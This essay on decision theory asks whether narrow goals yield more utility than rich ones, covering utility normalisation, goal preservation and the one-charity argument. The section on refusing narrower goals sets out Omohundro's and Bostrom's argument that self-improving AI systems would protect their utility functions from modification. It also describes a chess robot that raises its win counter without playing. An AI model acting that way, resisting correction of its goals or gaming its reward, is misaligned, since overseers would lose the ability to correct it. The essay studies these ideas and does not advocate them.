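# Complexity of human value: whether narrow goals yield more utility than a rich set of goals

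## The question and the terms it needs

Most people want several things for their own sake. A person may care about her friends, her health, good music and knowing what happened in 1914, without thinking that any of these matters only as a means to the others. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether all such goods reduce to a single one, with pleasure the usual candidate. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, raises a separate problem. It standardly models a rational agent as maximising a single quantity, utility, and some of the things people want are much easier to get than others. An agent with fewer goals, all of them easy to achieve, would seem to end up with more utility, which would make wanting many things a disadvantage and perhaps irrational.

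### The puzzle

In the thread *Utility maximization and complex values* on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, the original poster asked whether maximising expected utility destroys complex values. An expected utility maximiser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. A unit of utility counts the same whichever value it comes from. So if one of the agent's values yields much more utility per unit of resources than the rest, the agent would seem bound to put all its resources into that value and neglect the others.

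In one commenter's example, an agent gets 100 units of utility from each unit of pleasure, 50 from each kitten and 25 from each unit of mathematical knowledge, and these cost $10, $1 and $20 respectively. A dollar therefore buys 10 units of utility as pleasure, 50 as kittens or 1.25 as mathematics. With $1,000, the agent can get 50,000 units by buying only kittens, and any mix of goods gives less utility. Because the utilities and prices are fixed, the agent will keep buying only kittens however many it already has.

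The poster thought the agent could escape by rewriting its utility function to favour the neglected values or by discounting the value that threatens to dominate, but that either would lead to inconsistency. That objection holds only if the agent's utility was a simple sum to begin with. The same commenter pointed out that it might be a product, such as pleasure cubed times kittens squared times mathematics. An agent with 100 kittens and 2 units of mathematics would then gain about 2% from another kitten and 50% from another unit of mathematics, so it would stop adding kittens without revising its utility function. Someone else asked why a human utility function should be a product any more than a sum, and the commenter conceded that it need not be. The reply still works, because one coherent function that preserves several goals is enough to show that maximisation alone does not eliminate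 them. It leaves open which kind of function people have.

The poster's deeper reason for asking was wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres as a substitute for everything else. The poster rejected wireheading but could not find grounds for doing so. A Stone Age hunter-gatherer who learns about the opera, for example, has no earlier goal that defines its worth, so it is unclear how much utility he should assign to it. A number from introspection seemed to the poster too arbitrary to count as a measure. A physical unit would remove the arbitrariness, but it seemed to eliminate every value but one. If the unit is pleasant bodily sensation, the best outcome is wireheading, and if it is the number of people saved, saving people outweighs everything else. This is a better argument than the one about costs because it does not depend on low costs.

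Several people answered that a utility function describes preferences an agent already has, so the agent does not choose how much utility to assign. On this view, the hunter's doubt about the opera is ordinary uncertainty about how he would rank it. The poster replied that there may be no fixed ranking for him to discover, since the same man, brought up elsewhere, might have become a vegetarian mathematician. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a LessWrong post that grew out of this reply, concludes that there is no set of values a person "really" wants. (Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal to build an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.) Even if that is right, utility still does not need a physical unit, because a utility function can represent values that depend on upbringing for as long as the person holds them. The difficulty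 is in comparing the hunter's success with the mathematician's.

### Goals and utility functions

A final goal, which LessWrong writers usually call a "terminal value", is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. A woman buys a train ticket to get to work, goes to work for the wages, spends the wages on violin lessons, and plays the violin because she loves playing. Only the playing is a final goal. A person can also want something in both ways, as when she likes her job and needs the money.

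In everyday life, it is hard to tell whether someone values a thing for itself or as a means to something else, because the same action often serves several goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value*, an article for AI safety researchers, offers a test. Someone might say they value freedom only because it makes people happy, which sounds plausible because a little more freedom often does make people a little happier. But a very powerful agent that cared only about happiness would look for the most effective way to produce it, and that might be a very large number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom anywhere. Anyone who thinks this outcome is missing something values freedom as more than a means to happiness.

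People can also mistake instrumental goals for final ones. A participant in *Utility maximization and complex values* described a goal system in which one value, building safe AI, had come to dominate. Because that goal was so hard to reach, it had brought with it a whole system of instrumental goals, many of them social. Instrumental and final goals feel much alike from the inside, so being busy with many activities is poor evidence of having many final goals.

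A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes the agent prefers. If a man prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 30, 20 and 10. When outcomes are uncertain, the spacing between the numbers also matters. Coffee's number should be exactly halfway between the other two if he is indifferent between having coffee for certain and tossing a coin for tea or water. The numbers record his preferences and are not an additional thing he is trying to obtain, such as a pleasant feeling.

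Utilities also belong to whole outcomes, not to their ingredients. Another commenter in the thread imagined an agent who is unhappy with plenty of paper clips and no staples, just as unhappy with plenty of staples and no paper clips, and very happy with plenty of both. These outcomes have utilities of 0, 0 and 1. A paper clip has no utility of its own for this agent, so there is no ratio of utility to cost that could determine its decisions. *Fake Utility Functions*, a LessWrong post about the search for one supreme goal behind all the others, points out that a utility function can contain any number of terms.

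The term "utility function" also has a looser use that causes confusion here. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates "terminal" utility functions, which describe ultimate values, from "proximal" ones, which describe preferences over particular actions or states. New information can change an agent's proximal preferences without changing its ultimate values. For example, a woman may reverse her ranking of two flats when she learns the rent, though she still wants the same things from a home.

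It is doubtful that real people have utility functions. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* sets out the standard complaints that people in experiments typically depart from what utility theory recommends, and that the theory treats utilities as static and does not explain well why preferences change. A utility function is best treated as an idealisation, used to ask what would follow if a person's preferences were orderly.

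A narrow goal set contains one or very few final goals, which are goals held for their own sake and not only as a means to others. A runner who cared only about his marathon time would have a narrow set. A rich goal set contains many final goals. Most runners have a rich set, because they also want their marriages to last and their friends to be well, whether or not this helps their running.

### Four things that "complex values" can mean

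The most obvious meaning of "a rich set of goals" is a long list of final goals. The moral philosopher William Frankena's well-known list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. But a long list can be simple. A climber who wants to stand on every Scottish mountain above 3,000 feet, each for its own sake and not to complete the set, has hundreds of final goals, and one short rule generates them all. She need not disagree with anyone or care whether the summits differ from one another.

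In the AI literature, "complexity of value" refers to a separate matter, the length of the description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A line of code can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, so their complexity is low. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* page defines the term as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so a few simple rules cannot sum them up. Yudkowsky says that nobody could encode Frankena's list in one page of Python.

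He divides the thesis into three propositions. The first, intrinsic complexity, is that value consists of a large number of independent facts that no simple rule generates. The second, incompressibility, is that attempts to reduce those facts to an elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction to an AI happens to bring about the same results. The third, fragility, is that a description with a small part missing yields far less than a proportionate share of the value. For example, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value if the missing part was the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy it. The LessWrong Wiki compares this to a telephone number, where dialing nine correct digits out of ten does not reach a person 90% similar to your friend. Fragility is a separate claim that does not follow from length, since a long shopping list with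 one item left off still makes most of a dinner.

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so human values might have a short description after all. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a tiny program might pick them out by simulating one evolutionary history after another until a species like humanity appeared. He does not count this against the thesis, because the computation would be impossibly large and would create and discard billions of thinking races. His version of the thesis is about whether acceptable, practical methods could give an AI a simple goal that achieves enough of what matters. This is weaker than the claim about Kolmogorov complexity and more useful to engineers, but harder to use as a claim about human values themselves.

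A person can have one final goal that takes a very long description to specify. Yudkowsky imagines someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a simulated world. Each correction adds a detail that the earlier answers left open, such as that friends should be real and not hallucinated, and the AI then asks what a good friendship is. All the complexity in this example comes from the detail of a single goal, since there is no second person to disagree with and no demand for variety.

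How much people's values differ is a separate question from how complex those values are. Two football fans who each care only about their own club have narrow goals, describable in a few words, but they want incompatible outcomes when their clubs play each other. Two neighbours who share the same twenty final goals have no difference in values. It can take care to tell whether people's final goals really differ. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a forager who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to prove a theorem about a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A commenter replied that hardly any mathematician wants such a theorem for its own sake. Perhaps the computer scientist enjoys puzzles or wants status, in which case he and the forager may share more final goals than their daily lives suggest.

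Finally, variety can itself be something a person values. A collector may have the single goal of owning as varied a collection of beetles as possible. He has only one goal, it is short to state, and he may share it with every other collector, yet his cabinet is full of different things. The opposite case is a future, described in the LessWrong Wiki, that keeps every human value except novelty, so that people might replay one optimal experience forever. That experience could satisfy a very long list of goals without ever changing.

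The collector also shows that one cannot read the complexity of a goal off the complexity of what it brings about. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, another LessWrong post, takes issue with the assumption that complex values must lead to complex outcomes, and the reverse inference fails as well, since the plain wish to win at go has led to very intricate go-playing programs. For a finite set of options there is even a bound. A program can run through the options, score each one and print the best, so that

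K(best outcome) ≤ K(goal) + K(options) + a constant,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. A simple goal with a simply described set of options therefore has a best outcome that is simple in the technical sense, however various it looks. In the real world the options take a great deal of describing, and an outcome can be complex for that reason alone.

### The questions inside the puzzle

Once these meanings are separated, the original worry becomes several questions that can have different answers. One is whether the comparison makes sense. "More utility" has a clear meaning when one agent ranks its own options by its own utility function, as the buyer of kittens does. It is much less clear when a football fan gets the only thing she wants and her sister, who wants twenty things, gets fourteen of them, because neither woman's function specifies how to convert its units into the other's.

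Whether many goals within a single utility function reduce to one depends on the function's shape and on prices. Participants in the LessWrong thread argued about this by analogy. One side pointed to specialised companies, and the other compared a dinner of many dishes with ice cream.

Which desires would be better to have is a further question. Someone who took a pill that left her wanting nothing but crosswords would be easy to satisfy. Whether she would be better off depends on what makes a life go well, which a utility function doesn't measure because it takes her desires as given.

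People have also long disputed whether all these goals reduce to a single one. Muehlhauser and Helm, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. According to the LessWrong Wiki, though, it is still coherent to suppose that only some of the things people value matter morally, and that those few are simple.

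The last question is whether diversity is good, which is a separate question for the goals of one agent, the goals of a society's members, the experiences in a life and the lives in a population. In each case diversity might be good only as a means. A comment on *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* treats a preference for pluralism and moderation over "naive narrow optimization" as higher-level utility maximisation, in which the agent pursues several aims because that strategy yields more utility. An agent with a single final goal could accept this argument and keep that goal. To show that diversity is good in itself, someone would have to find a case where it brings no further benefit but losing it still makes things worse.

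## Comparing utility between different sets of goals

Claiming that a person with few goals gets more utility than a person with many requires a scale that covers both. Standard utility theory does not supply one, because it derives each person's utilities only from that person's own preferences.

### How preferences become numbers

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out the theorem's four axioms. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if B lies between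 A and C in her ranking, she likes some gamble between A and C exactly as much as B. Independence means that if she likes B at least as much as A, she also likes a 30% chance of B at least as much as a 30% chance of A, provided the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases (and likewise for any other percentage).

An agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u if and only if her preferences satisfy all four axioms.

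In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she likes Bangkok exactly as much as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5.

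Both sets of numbers are correct. The second is u' = 4u + 1, and any u' = a·u + b with a positive a represents the same preferences as u. This is because the probabilities in a lottery L add up to 1, so that

EU'(L) = Σ p·(a·u + b) = a·EU(L) + b.

Multiplying every outcome's utility by a positive number a and adding b does the same to the expected utility of every lottery, so the lotteries keep their order. No other change is allowed, because once two outcomes have utilities, the agent's choices between lotteries determine the rest. Celsius and Fahrenheit are equally good temperature scales that differ in the same way. Ratios between differences in utility are the same on every permitted scale, so Cardiff always beats Bangkok by a third as much as Bangkok beats Amsterdam.

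Because a and b can be chosen separately for each person, two people's utilities share no unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two travellers with identical preferences over Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, including lotteries between them. One may find Cardiff wonderful and Amsterdam unbearable, while the other finds all three cities fairly bad. Their preferences don't reveal this difference, so their utility functions cannot determine which of them should get the trip to Cardiff if the other has to go to Bangkok. William Stanley Jevons raised the same worry in the nineteenth century, before the theorem. Narens and Luce (1983) quote him as seeing no means of comparing the amount of feeling in one mind with the amount in another.

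The axioms are also harder to satisfy for someone who wants many things. A runner who cares only about finishing a marathon can rank any two futures by her chance of finishing. A person who cares about both literacy and long life may not be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. The encyclopedia uses this example to show why completeness is doubtful. Transitivity can fail too. A buyer who compares cars A and B mainly on speed, B and C mainly on safety, and A and C mainly on looks might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

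The usual reply is that such a buyer would pay a little for each exchange and end up with her original car and less money. That gives her a good reason to order her preferences consistently, but not to stop caring about safety or looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that can't be ranked on a common scale as one of the main challenges to expected utility theory. But comparing few goals with many is difficult even when everyone's preferences are consistently ordered.

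### One out of one, or three out of five

Suppose Nora has a single final goal, to finish a marathon, and she finishes one. Ruth has five: to play the cello well, to raise a child, to write a history of her village, to see the Himalayas and to make peace with her brother. She gives them equal weight, so she would be indifferent between achieving three for certain and a 60% chance of achieving all five with a 40% chance of achieving none. She achieves the first three but not the last two.

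There are at least three natural ways to score them.

| Measure | Nora | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved | 1 | 3 |
| Share of the best conceivable result | 100% | 60% |
| Share of the best feasible result | 100% | 100% |

Ruth does better if we count achieved goals, but the count depends on how we divide goals. Nora could treat her marathon as 26 separate miles, each of which she wants to finish for its own sake, and achieve more goals than Ruth without running any further. Counting also treats a marathon and a child as equal successes, which neither woman's preferences support.

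Nora scores higher on the share of the best conceivable result, which is the measure that makes narrow goals look efficient. If Ruth took up a sixth wish, say to visit Mars, her score would fall from 60% to 50% even though nothing in her life had got worse. The score rises when people achieve more, but also when they want less, so a higher score doesn't show which has happened.

One way to compare agents is by the share of the best feasible result each achieves. Any agent who makes the best of their circumstances scores 100%, whatever their goals, so this is a fair measure of how well someone chooses but can't rank sets of goals.

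None of these measures follows from the theorem. Nora's utility function might assign 1 to her success and Ruth's might assign 3 to hers, but if we multiplied all of Nora's numbers by ten, they would represent her preferences equally well and put her ahead by 10 to 3.

### Two proposals for a common scale

Economists and philosophers have tried to choose a and b for each person by a general rule, a procedure known as normalisation. The simplest rule gives everyone's worst outcome 0 and everyone's best outcome 1. This is range normalisation, or the "zero-one rule":

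u*(x) = (u(x) − worst) / (best − worst).

The rule gives Nora 1 and Ruth 0.6 when it is applied to every conceivable outcome. It gives both of them 1 when it is applied only to the outcomes each could bring about, if the worst each could do is to achieve nothing. So two rows of the table use the same rule with different lists of outcomes. Using the rule to compare people assumes that the distance from worst to best is the same for everybody, and that the outcomes in between don't affect the scale.

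Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how far the utilities typically lie from their average. This gives everyone's utilities the same typical spread, whereas range normalisation equalises the distance between the highest and lowest utilities. Variance normalisation requires a weight for every possible outcome, because the average and standard deviation depend on those weights.

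Suppose that each goal independently has an even chance of success. Nora's utility is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its standard deviation is 0.5. Ruth's utility is distributed like the number of heads in five coin tosses, so its variance is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 and its standard deviation is about 1.12. Measured in standard deviations from the worst outcome, Nora's success is worth 1/0.5 = 2 and Ruth's is worth 3/1.12, or about 2.7, so Ruth is now ahead. A person with several independent goals seldom achieves all or none of them, so her results cluster in the middle, and each goal counts for more than it does when utility is scaled only by the best and worst outcomes.

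But variance fixes only the unit. If we count from the average outcome instead of the worst, Nora is 1 unit up and Ruth only 0.45, so Nora is ahead again. If each goal had a one-in-ten chance of success, Ruth would be ahead even when counting from the average, by about 3.7 units to 3. The ranking depends on the starting point and the assumed odds, even when both women's lives stay the same.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the fullest case for variance in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mainly about a person who has to weigh moral theories against each other without being sure which is true, but the same mathematics applies to two people with different preferences. Their guiding idea is "equal say", which means that theories in which a person has equal confidence should have equal influence over her decisions.

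Range normalisation fails this test in their example of Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. On the utilitarian theory, value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones, and ordinary decisions make only a tiny difference on that scale. On the absolutist theory, every act is either permitted or forbidden, so a single lie makes the full difference between best and worst. Once the ranges are equal, lying to a murderer at the door is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie should then tell the murderer the truth, even if her confidence in absolutism were 0.000001%. Nora resembles the absolutist theory, since all her outcomes fall into two classes. Under range normalisation, success moves her from the bottom of the scale to the top, whereas most of what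 happens to Ruth moves her by one fifth.

This is a strong argument against range normalisation as a way of sharing out influence, though the case for variance is less secure. The economist Amartya Sen objected to the zero-one rule on the grounds that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as giving the worst option 0 and making the utilities of all the options add up to 1. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a LessWrong post, checks several rules against a list of desirable properties, and only range normalisation satisfies them all. Variance normalisation fails one because adding a duplicate of an existing option can change its results, though this matters less if the options already have weights. A collaborator of MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that their joint search for a principled rule "in a certain sense" failed.

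Even if one of these rules assigns Nora more utility, that may not show that she really gets more. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rule. A rule might describe how two people's utilities really compare. It might be a fair way to combine their preferences whatever the true comparison is, for instance by stopping someone with enormously strong preferences from dominating everyone else. Or it might be a convention for people whose utilities don't really compare at all. Only a descriptive rule could establish that narrow goals yield more utility, and the three authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how utilities really compare. Giving each voter one vote can be fair even if some voters care more about the result than others.

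### Why an agent would refuse narrower goals

The comparison may be easier within a single life, but it still depends on a utility function. If Ruth asks whether she would do better with fewer goals, she has to judge by her present utility function, and there is an argument that she will usually refuse to change it.

1. An agent chooses the option that does best by the goals it has when it chooses.
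2. Its later actions will serve the goals it has later.
3. So if its final goals change, its later actions will do less for its present goals.
4. The change brings no other benefit, by its present goals, that makes up for the loss.
5. Therefore the agent will refuse the change.

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) used this reasoning to predict that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference transcript, he imagined an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against everything it used to care about. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the tendency to prevent such changes "goal-content integrity". He adds that it applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will revise its instrumental goals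 whenever it learns of a better way to achieve its final ones.

A familiar example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. He knows that if he took it, he would kill people and be content to have done so. He is not tempted by that future contentment, because he now wants people to live.

Ruth's case has the same structure. Suppose a pill would leave her wanting only to play the cello. She would then achieve everything she wanted, and her score would rise from 60% to 100%. But she would neglect the child and the book except when attending to them helped her playing. The happiness maximiser that Yudkowsky describes drops freedom for the same reason. By Ruth's present goals, the pill would leave her with 1 instead of 3, so she refuses it. The 100% is correct only under the utility function she would have after taking the pill.

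A milder pill would remove only Ruth's wishes to see the Himalayas and to make peace with her brother. If she is certain that both are impossible, she loses nothing by taking it, judged by her present goals. Premise 3 is then false, and the argument gives her no reason to take or refuse the pill. But if there is a 10% chance that her brother will relent, and she would not answer his letter if she no longer cared, taking the pill means she can expect to achieve 0.1 fewer of her present goals.

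Nora would also refuse a pill that added Ruth's five goals to her own, because playing the cello would take time away from training. Since each of them has reason to keep her own goals, the argument cannot show that either set is better. It does show that a rational agent with many goals need not want fewer.

### When it pays to change goals

Premise 4 can fail, most clearly when other people are involved. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to smash Ruth's cello and burn her manuscript unless she lets him publish the history as his own. She would keep two of her three achievable goals by yielding but only one by refusing, so she would yield. The blackmailer makes the threat because he knows this.

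Now suppose Ruth could take a pill that gave her a new final goal, stronger than all the others, of never giving in to threats, and that the blackmailer could see she had taken it. He would no longer gain anything by threatening her, and if he drops the plan she keeps all three. With probability q he goes ahead anyway, and she refuses and keeps only one. By her present goals the pill is worth 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q, against 2 without it, so she should take it if q is below one half. It can therefore be rational for a person to become someone who will later act against her present goals. If Ruth took the pill and was threatened anyway, she would refuse and lose more than she had to.

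Omohundro credits a similar case to Carl Shulman, in which an agent adds to its utility function a desire for retribution, even to its own detriment, and reveals this desire to deter others. Bostrom describes agents that adopt keeping their promises as a final goal and let others verify this, so that potential partners will trust them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, likewise argue that an advanced AI might have reason to change its goals to cooperate and bargain better.

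In all these cases the agent adds a goal, but losing one could also be worthwhile. Ruth's brother, who hates the idea of the book, might offer to make peace and pay for an operation on her heart, on condition that she truly stops wanting to write it. She would then have the cello, the child, her brother and the Himalayas, four of her five original goals. She should accept, which would leave her with a narrower set. The change is justified because it does more for the goals she started with, not because the new set is easier to satisfy.

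Bostrom and Omohundro list further exceptions. Storing the rarely used parts of a complicated utility function may take more resources than those parts are worth, in which case an agent would delete them. An agent may also have final goals about its own goals, as when someone wants to become a person moved by compassion.

One such goal, the wish to be satisfied whatever one's other goals are, seems to be what makes the original puzzle tempting. Suppose Ruth has this wish as a sixth final goal, worth w times the share of her other goals that she achieves. If she keeps all five of those, her total is 3 + 0.6w. If she takes the pill that leaves her wanting only the cello, it is 1 + w. The pill is better only if w is greater than 5, so being satisfied would have to matter more to her than the cello, the child, the book, the mountains and her brother put together. The milder pill, which removes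 only the two impossible wishes, gives her 3 + w, and she should take it if she cares about satisfaction at all. The wish to be satisfied is therefore a reason to give up hopeless goals, but it justifies giving up achievable ones only when it outweighs everything else.

At the extreme is an agent that wants nothing except to be satisfied. It would indeed adopt the easiest goals available. Omohundro's chess robot is a mechanical version: if its utility function rewards a high number in the register that counts its wins, it can simply increase the number without playing, whereas a robot whose utility function is about winning actual games gains nothing from this. But an agent like that already has a narrow goal set, and its other "goals" were only ever means. Its behaviour is no guide for someone who wants her child to thrive. (Whether satisfaction is what makes a life good is a separate matter,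 since a person can want things other than her own well-being.)

The argument also changes when an agent is unsure what its final goals are. Ruth may wonder whether she really wants to see the Himalayas or only absorbed the wish from her father. If she looks into it and drops the wish, she has corrected a belief about her goals, which is consistent with the argument. Bostrom suggests that people often seem happy to let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are.

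An enquiry into one's own goals is easy to corrupt. If Ruth judges her life by whatever goals she ends up believing in, she has a motive to get herself persuaded that she only ever wanted to play the cello. She would gain nothing from this if she judged her life by what her goals really are. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies this problem for AI systems that learn their values, and points out that an agent's existing values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning. He reports a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to different utility functions, but says this design may be too restrictive. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises a more basic puzzle. Judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard, and it is then unclear why that standard isn't the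 real final value.

### Wanting utility for its own sake

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing to which the calculation of expected values applies. It misreads their theorem to say that a rational agent ultimately wants utility, and that Ruth should therefore treat her five goals as routes to it and take the easiest.

Trying to make utility an agent's only goal leads to circularity. Whether she prefers tea or coffee depends on which has more utility for her, but tea has more utility for her only if she prefers it. Any ranking would fit, so the supposed goal gives her no reason to choose anything. Defining "utility" as something definite, such as pleasure or a number in a register, removes the circularity. The goal is then coherent, but it is one goal among others, and a given agent may not have it.

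The opposite desire, not to maximise expected utility, causes a worse problem. The blog post *A desire that thwarts decision theory* imagines someone with this desire and a weaker desire for apples, who must choose between an apple and a banana. If only the apple maximises expected utility, taking it frustrates her stronger desire, so the banana is better. If only the banana does, the apple satisfies both desires and the banana neither, so the apple is better. If the two are equal, both frustrate the stronger desire but only the apple satisfies the weaker one, so the apple is again better. Each assumption leads to a contradiction, so at least one of the fruits cannot have a well-defined expected utility.

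The example shows that a desire about utility differs from a desire for something like apples, because utility sums up how the agent ranks whole outcomes. If her ranking also depends on her attitude to utility, the summary has to take account of itself, and there may be no consistent way to do that.

### Whether final goals need a defence

Much of this rests on a view of reason that goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On the view now called Humean, people can use reason to work out how to get what they want and whether their wants are consistent, but not to choose their final goals. An efficient means achieves an end with few resources. A final goal is not a means, so calling it inefficient makes no sense until someone names another end that it is supposed to serve. If a friend told Ruth that raising a child was an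 inefficient way to live, she could ask what end it was supposed to serve.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which values are appropriate. But the same article notes that there are many ways to have consistent preferences, and surely not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's own true ends. Reason may therefore require more than the consistency required by the axioms of decision theory.

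The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that some final preferences are irrational even when they are consistent. In a case that Bostrom quotes, a man cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, though he knows he will mind the agony as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs and may be excellent at planning. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational and says only that he need not be unintelligent.

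A strict Humean has to accept the man's indifference as just another preference, which is hard to believe. If Parfit is right, final goals can be criticized, but this criticism doesn't support the view that rich goals are irrational because they are hard to satisfy. The man's indifference seems wrong because it distinguishes arbitrarily between his suffering on one day and his suffering on another. His preferences are in one respect easier to satisfy than most people's, since he has one day fewer each week to plan for, but that doesn't make them more reasonable.

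## When an agent with many goals should pursue only one

Even if Ruth has good reason to keep all her goals, she still has to divide her time between them, and the best division may give all of it to one goal. This depends largely on the shape of her utility function.

### Ten hours and two goals

Suppose Ruth has 10 free hours a week and spends x of them on the cello and y on her village history. Here are three utility functions she might have, with the best way to divide the hours under each.

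| Utility function | Best x and y | Utility at the best split | Utility with all 10 hours on the cello |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 2y | 10 and 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 3√x + 2√y | about 6.9 and 3.1 | about 11.4 | about 9.5 |
| xy | 5 and 5 | 25 | 0 |

It only makes sense to compare utilities within a row, because each function represents different preferences.

The results depend on marginal value, the rate at which utility rises as Ruth spends a little more time on something. Under the first function, an hour of cello always adds 3 and an hour of history always adds 2. Moving an hour from history to the cello therefore always gains 1, so she spends all her time on the cello. The agent who bought only kittens had the same kind of function.

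Under the second function, each further hour adds less than the one before. If Ruth spent all 10 hours on the cello, the marginal value of cello time would have fallen to about 0.47 per hour, while a first hour of history would add 2. She should move time to history until the two marginal values are equal:

3/(2√x) = 1/√y, so x/y = 9/4.

With 10 hours, that gives 6.9 hours for the cello and 3.1 for the history. At that point, a little more time on either adds about 0.57 units of utility per hour.

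The third function makes the goals complementary, so each is worth more when Ruth has more of the other. The marginal value of cello time is y and the marginal value of history time is x. If she spends 8 hours on the cello and 2 on history, another hour of cello is worth 2 and another hour of history is worth 8, so she should move hours to history until she spends 5 on each.

Pursuing only one goal can be best even when its marginal value diminishes. Suppose Ruth has 10 hours and her utility is 3√x + 0.4y, where x is hours of cello and y is hours of history. Even the tenth hour of cello adds more than the 0.4 she would get from an hour of history, so she should spend all her time on the cello. She should start on history only if she has more than about 14 hours. Some goals also have increasing marginal value, as when a little practice achieves almost nothing. If her utility were x² + y²,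 spending all 10 hours on either goal would yield 100, while an even split would yield only 50.

### Giving everything to one charity

The economist Landsburg (1997) argued in *Giving your all* that people who care about those their donations help should give to only one charity. A typical donation is such a tiny part of a charity's budget that it barely changes how much good the next dollar does there. This holds even though charities surely have diminishing marginal value, because the first million dollars spent on hunger should feed the people who are easiest to reach. Ruth's case is different because her 10 hours are all the time that anyone will spend on her cello playing.

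Suppose the good a charity does is proportional to the square root of its budget, and the budget is $100 million. A gift of $1,000 then lowers the value of the next dollar by about 0.0005%. If, before the gift, a dollar did more good at this charity than at any other, it almost certainly still does, so the donor's next $1,000 should go there too.

*The one charity theorem* gives the general proof. If u is a smooth function of the amounts X = (x₁, …, xₙ) that a donor gives to n charities, and the total is small, then

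u(X) ≈ u(0) + ∇u · X,

where ∇u lists the marginal value of a dollar at each charity. This is a linear function like 3x + 2y, so the whole gift should go to the charity with the highest marginal value. Uncertainty about which charity is best makes no difference, because the donor can average over the possibilities and still have a smooth function.

Landsburg also imagines someone who plans to give to both CARE, which fights hunger, and the American Cancer Society. If she learned that a stranger had just given to CARE, she would have no reason to give her own first donation to the cancer society instead. Since the stranger's money helps hungry people just as much as hers would, her own first gift to CARE also gives her no reason to send her second to the cancer society.

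Landsburg suspects that people who split their donations often do so to feel good. A donor may get most of the pleasure of supporting a cause from her first $20, so if she wants that pleasure, it is rational for her to support several causes. But according to a passage on the economics website Econlib (2008), people who give to feel better about themselves feel better only because they believe they are improving the world. If so, a donor who accepts Landsburg's argument should find splitting less satisfying.

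The journalist Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, objects that Landsburg treats the total amount a person gives as fixed. An appeal from a second charity might bring in money that the donor would otherwise have spent on herself, in which case the first charity loses nothing. This is a good reason not to discourage people from splitting their donations, but the extra money would still do more good at the first charity. Fairness does not require splitting either. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics points out that being fair to all people does not mean giving equally to all charities.

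The argument fails when a gift is large enough to change the marginal values. A billionaire who gives $100 million to the charity in the example doubles its budget and lowers the value of the next dollar by 29%, which could easily make another charity the better choice. The argument can also fail for small gifts if the value does not change smoothly with the amount given. A campaign group whose influence depends on its number of members may gain much more from someone's first $20, which makes her a member, than from her second $20.

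The fact that two charities complement each other is not enough reason for a small donor to split a donation between them. If their budgets are $100 million and $50 million, and the good they do together is the product of their budgets, the donor should still give everything to the poorer one. A commenter on *On charities and linear utility* accepted that two charities might sometimes do more good together than either could with all the money, but thought this so rare for individual donors that they could ignore it.

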